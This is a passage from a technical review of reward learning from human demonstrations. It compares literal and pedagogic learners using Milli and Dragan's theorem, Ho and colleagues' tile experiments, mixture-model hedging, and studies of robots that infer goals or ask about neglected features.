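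A second pair of experiments concerned how the environment works. Green tiles could throw the player two squares forward, either usually ("strong") or only sometimes ("weak"). Eighty demonstrators played with or without the aim of showing a partner which kind they had. Those who were showing jumped more, and more of their jumps risked landing on a penalty tile. An observer can infer from such a risk that the demonstrator expects the jump to work. The odds that an observer would answer correctly more than doubled when the demonstrator was showing, but telling observers that the demonstration was meant to communicate had no effect. Ho and colleagues suggest that interpreting the demonstrations better could add little because there were only two possible answers and the demonstrations were already so effective.

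These results suggest that getting the person to teach a reward-learning system is more worthwhile than changing the system's likelihood, because a literal learner already gets much of the benefit when the person teaches well.

### Why the literal assumption is safer

Milli and Dragan ask whether it is worse to interpret a teacher literally or to assume that someone who is only doing the task is teaching. In their example, a robot knows that people may walk on the pavement and has to work out whether they may also walk on the grass. If the grass is allowed, a literal human, who is only doing the task, is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human would always take the grass to show that it is allowed.

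Now the robot sees someone on the pavement. If both possibilities were equally probable beforehand, a literal robot assigns probability 2/3 to the grass being forbidden. A pedagogic robot is certain that it is forbidden, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. If the human is a teacher, the literal robot's conclusion is right but too weak. But if she is literal and the grass is allowed, the pedagogic robot is certain of something false. Later evidence can't correct it, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero.

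The general result concerns two humans and two robots:

- H0, the literal human, acts on the reward without trying to teach.
- R0, the literal robot, responds to H0 in the best possible way.
- H1, the pedagogic human, adapts her behaviour to inform R0.
- R1, the pedagogic robot, responds to H1 in the best possible way.

Let U(H,R) be the payoff of a pair, which the human and the robot share. It could be the accuracy of the robot's inference or the return it later earns. Then

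U(H1,R1) ≥ U(H1,R0) ≥ U(H0,R0) ≥ U(H0,R1)

and the proof needs one line for each inequality:

1. R1 is the best response to H1, so no other robot does better with H1.
2. H1 improves on H0 when the robot is R0, or at least does no worse.
3. R0 is the best response to H0, so no other robot does better with H0.

Of the two mismatched pairs, U(H1,R0), which has the literal robot, is better than U(H0,R1). The proof assumes little about the human, who can be irrational in any way as long as her attempt to teach does not backfire. The robot, however, must have a correct model of the human it was built for and use it perfectly.

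The corridor gives a numerical example. As in the last section, A, B and C are equally probable and the demonstrator shows one action. A literal demonstrator starts in state 2, 3 or 4 at random, and a teacher follows the model of Shafto and colleagues with n = 4. The learner then has to act from state 4:

| Demonstrator | Learner | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Teaches | Pedagogic | 0.959 |
| Teaches | Literal | 0.950 |
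| Performs the task | Literal | 0.906 |
| Performs the task | Pedagogic | 0.869 |

The two learners act differently only after seeing "left" in state 2, when the literal one goes left from state 4 and the pedagogic one goes right. A learner that assumes the demonstrator is teaching gains 0.009 if it is right and loses 0.037 if it is wrong. The assumption therefore helps on average only if the probability that the demonstrator is teaching exceeds about 79%.

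The theorem guarantees that the literal learner has the better worst case, but it doesn't determine that threshold. In another task, the gain from assuming a teacher could exceed the loss. A designer who is fairly sure that the demonstrator is teaching could then reasonably choose the pedagogic learner.

### A test on human demonstrations

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on the coloured-tile demonstrations, from the experiment with 60 participants and eight possible rewards. Their literal robot is a BIRL learner with a softmax likelihood. Their pedagogic robot assumes that the human maximises the reward plus a bonus for every increase in the literal robot's probability of the truth. The models and their parameters come from Ho, Littman and colleagues, in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, who had chosen parameters that matched people's behaviour well. Each robot guessed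 the most probable of the eight rewards. From most to least accurate, the pairs were:

1. the literal robot with people who were teaching
2. the pedagogic robot with people who were teaching
3. the literal robot with people who were doing the task
4. the pedagogic robot with people who were doing the task.

As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot with literal people did significantly worse than the literal robot with teachers. The theorem also predicts that the pedagogic robot with teachers will do best, but its results didn't differ significantly from those of the literal robot with teachers. The data therefore don't show that a literal robot is better for people who teach, but they also show no advantage that would justify the risk of using a pedagogic one. The pedagogic robot did do better in simulations with humans who followed the pedagogic model exactly, so the advantage is missing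 because real people differ from that model.

One explanation is that people vary in whether they teach. The literal model fit 89.7% of the people who were only doing the task better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for just 70.0% of those who were supposed to be teaching. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70% of people taught, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points, to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed.

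They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two styles from one action to the next. The single mixture that best fitted the whole group was half and half, and even a mixture with 1% of one style fitted far better than either pure model. The pedagogic robot still reached 97% in a simulation where everyone used the half-and-half mixture, but dropped to 90% again when each simulated person used the mixture that best fitted a real participant.

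This explains only part of the failure. In the simulations, a pedagogic robot with 90% accuracy would still have outperformed the literal one, but with real people it did not. Participants must also have departed from the model in ways that neither style captures, and those departures reduced the pedagogic robot's performance more than the literal robot's.

### Hedging between the two assumptions

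A learner can assign a probability to each kind of demonstrator and update these probabilities along with its beliefs about the reward. In the corridor, suppose the learner starts with a 50% probability that the demonstrator is teaching. After it sees "left" in state 2, this falls to 15%, because a teacher with any of the three rewards would rarely choose such an uninformative action. The learner then goes left from state 4, as a literal learner would. If both models of the demonstrator and their prior probabilities are correct, this learner does at least as well on average as one that assumes a single kind of demonstrator.

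Ho and colleagues built an observer of this kind in 2020 and ran it on their participants' trajectories. It learned more from the Show trajectories than from the Do trajectories. It also gave the Show trajectories a higher probability of being communicative, but only by about 0.09 for the coloured tiles and 0.17 for the jumping tiles. In these tasks, a person's path was fairly weak evidence of whether she was teaching.

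In the closest thing to a test of hedging on human data, Milli and Dragan gave their pedagogic robot the mixture model. This model predicted the teachers' behaviour much better than the pure pedagogic model did, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. A mixture protects the learner if each person follows one of its components, but it can't correct for behaviour that none of the components describes.

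They also prove that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences. Their example has two possible rewards and three possible behaviours. The first behaviour occurs only under the first reward, the third only under the second reward, and the middle one under both. The first model matches the observed frequencies exactly and makes the data four times as probable as the second model does. Yet when the robot infers the rewards from the behaviour, the second model gives the true rewards a higher joint probability, 0.148 against 0.125. (The published formula for the second model contains a cube that should be a square. Taken literally, it would reverse the result.)

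In this example, the second model's error happens to cancel an error in the robot's prior, which treats the two rewards as equally probable even though the second occurs twice as often in the data. With a correct prior, the first model would also give the better inferences. The claim doesn't depend on this coincidence, as long as both models are imperfect. A model can predict behaviour well when that behaviour identifies the reward under any reasonable model, and still be wrong about ambiguous behaviour, where the inference depends on the model.

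A small λ in BIO-IRL is a cruder way to hedge. In the corridor, the learner still goes left from state 4 at λ = 1, but it goes right at λ = 10. A small λ limits the harm because the learner concludes less from every demonstration, whether or not it was a lesson. Unlike the mixture, it doesn't let the learner infer from the demonstration whether it was a lesson.

### Robots that respond to the person

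Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) defend the pedagogic assumption in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* with the example of a robot that helps with the task while it infers the goal. The human and the robot take turns placing blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and two more will complete one of two shapes. The first shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the second needs one at the side and one on top, placed in either order.

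If the human places a block at the side, a literal robot reasons that this was the only good move for the first shape but one of two good moves for the second. If the first shape had a prior probability of b, its posterior probability is at most

2b / (1 + b)

however rational the robot assumes the human to be. With b = 1/2 this gives 2/3, the same as for the pavement. With b below 1/3 it stays below one half, and the robot builds the second shape. A block on top doesn't help either, since it fits only the second shape. Someone who wants the first shape therefore has no move that will get it.

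Lazarski and Fernández Fisac let the robot reason about a human who anticipates the literal robot's response. This human's best move is "side" only if she wants the first shape, and "top" only if she wants the second, so the pedagogic robot can identify either shape from one move, whatever its prior. They prove that one round of such reasoning is optimal whenever every goal has its own distinguishing moves and using them carries no penalty. They argue that this robot gives people more control, whether or not its model of them is accurate.

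Only people who follow the convention have that control. Suppose the first shape has a prior probability of 0.2. With humans who use the convention, the pedagogic robot always builds the right shape, while the literal robot always builds the second shape and is right 80% of the time. But a human who wants the second shape and isn't trying to signal will start at the side half the time, and the pedagogic robot will then build the wrong shape. With humans who don't signal, the pedagogic robot is therefore right 60% of the time, and the literal robot is still right 80% of the time. The pedagogic robot is the better choice only if more than half of its users know the convention. People might learn it after a few turns with the robot, but Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested their method only in simulation, without human participants. Someone whose behaviour is recorded and passed to the learner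 later has no chance to learn the convention.

Earlier work with artificial teachers reported large gains. Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani (2022), in *Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments*, used two simulated robot arms, three blocks and 35 possible goals. A pedagogical teacher received extra reward during training when it could infer its own goal from its own trajectory. In situations where one arrangement could satisfy two goals, its demonstrations were ambiguous 9% of the time, compared with 64% for an ordinary teacher. A pragmatic learner received the same kind of extra reward while it practised. The scores below multiply how often the learner inferred the goal correctly by how often it could reach the goals:

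| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher, literal learner | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Pedagogical teacher, literal learner | 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Pedagogical teacher, pragmatic learner | 0.62 | 0.82 |

The pragmatic learner did better even with an ordinary teacher, but "pragmatic" means something different here than in Milli and Dragan, so the result doesn't contradict theirs. This learner trains its own policy to behave recognisably differently for each goal, then uses that policy to interpret the demonstrations. It doesn't assume that the teacher chose them to be helpful. The teacher also tells it whether each guess was right. The experiment is good evidence for this training method when demonstrations are scarce, but it doesn't measure the risk of assuming that a demonstrator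 is teaching when they are only performing the task.

*Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions* (Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud, 2022), a smaller study by the same researchers, addresses that question more directly. Agents draw two coloured balls from a bucket, and some combinations achieve a goal. Most of the balls are purple. If the tutor keeps avoiding them, the pragmatic learner concludes that the tutor is choosing on purpose and that purple balls don't matter. The learner checks for signs that the tutor is choosing deliberately before it relies on them, and it did best with a pedagogical tutor. The check was easy in this toy task because the learner knew how often each colour would come up by chance.

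### Which demonstrations are lessons

Even people who know that they are teaching a robot can leave out the information it most needs. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who demonstrates how to carry a cup across a table. She concentrates on keeping it upright and passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. In the paper's model, the likelihood doesn't depend on the weight of a feature that the demonstrator neglects.

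Twelve people guided a real robot arm with a mug. Everyone knew the four aims of the task and heard them again before each condition. In one condition the robot only requested more demonstrations, in another it first performed its current behaviour, and in the third it named the feature it was uncertain about. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature, but got worse by 0.018 when it only requested demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first performed its behaviour.

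The study is small, and the robot always named the right feature. The learner also gave that feature more weight in the demonstrations that followed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations' quality. Still, the study suggests a reason to distrust inferences from what a demonstrator left out. A teacher who doesn't know what the learner is missing may accidentally omit the most informative demonstration, and a pedagogic learner would treat the omission as deliberate.

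The coloured-tile experiment offered nearly ideal conditions for teaching. The demonstrators knew that someone would learn from them, had practised the learner's problem themselves, earned money if the lesson worked, and could take detours without penalty. A person who records examples for a household robot might meet most of these conditions, especially if the robot can report gaps in what it has learned. An explicit signal that a demonstration is meant to teach also helps. Ho and colleagues discuss an experiment by Butler and Markman in which an adult placed a magnetic block on some paper clips. Four-year-olds explored the block's properties more if the adult had first said "Look, watch this" than if the adult had placed it just as deliberately without addressing them.

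Logged behaviour meets none of these conditions. Drivers recorded on a freeway, poker players in past hands and foraging animals whose tracks are recorded are all performing a task rather than teaching it. Circumstance determines which situations appear in such data, so a missing situation is not a hint about the reward. A learner should interpret these data literally, however small its λ would otherwise be.

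Many robot datasets fall in between, because the demonstrator chooses the actions while an engineer chooses where each demonstration starts. The demonstrator may then choose the path in order to teach, but not the starting state. If an engineer placed the corridor agent in state 2, the fact that it didn't start in state 4 is no evidence against B.
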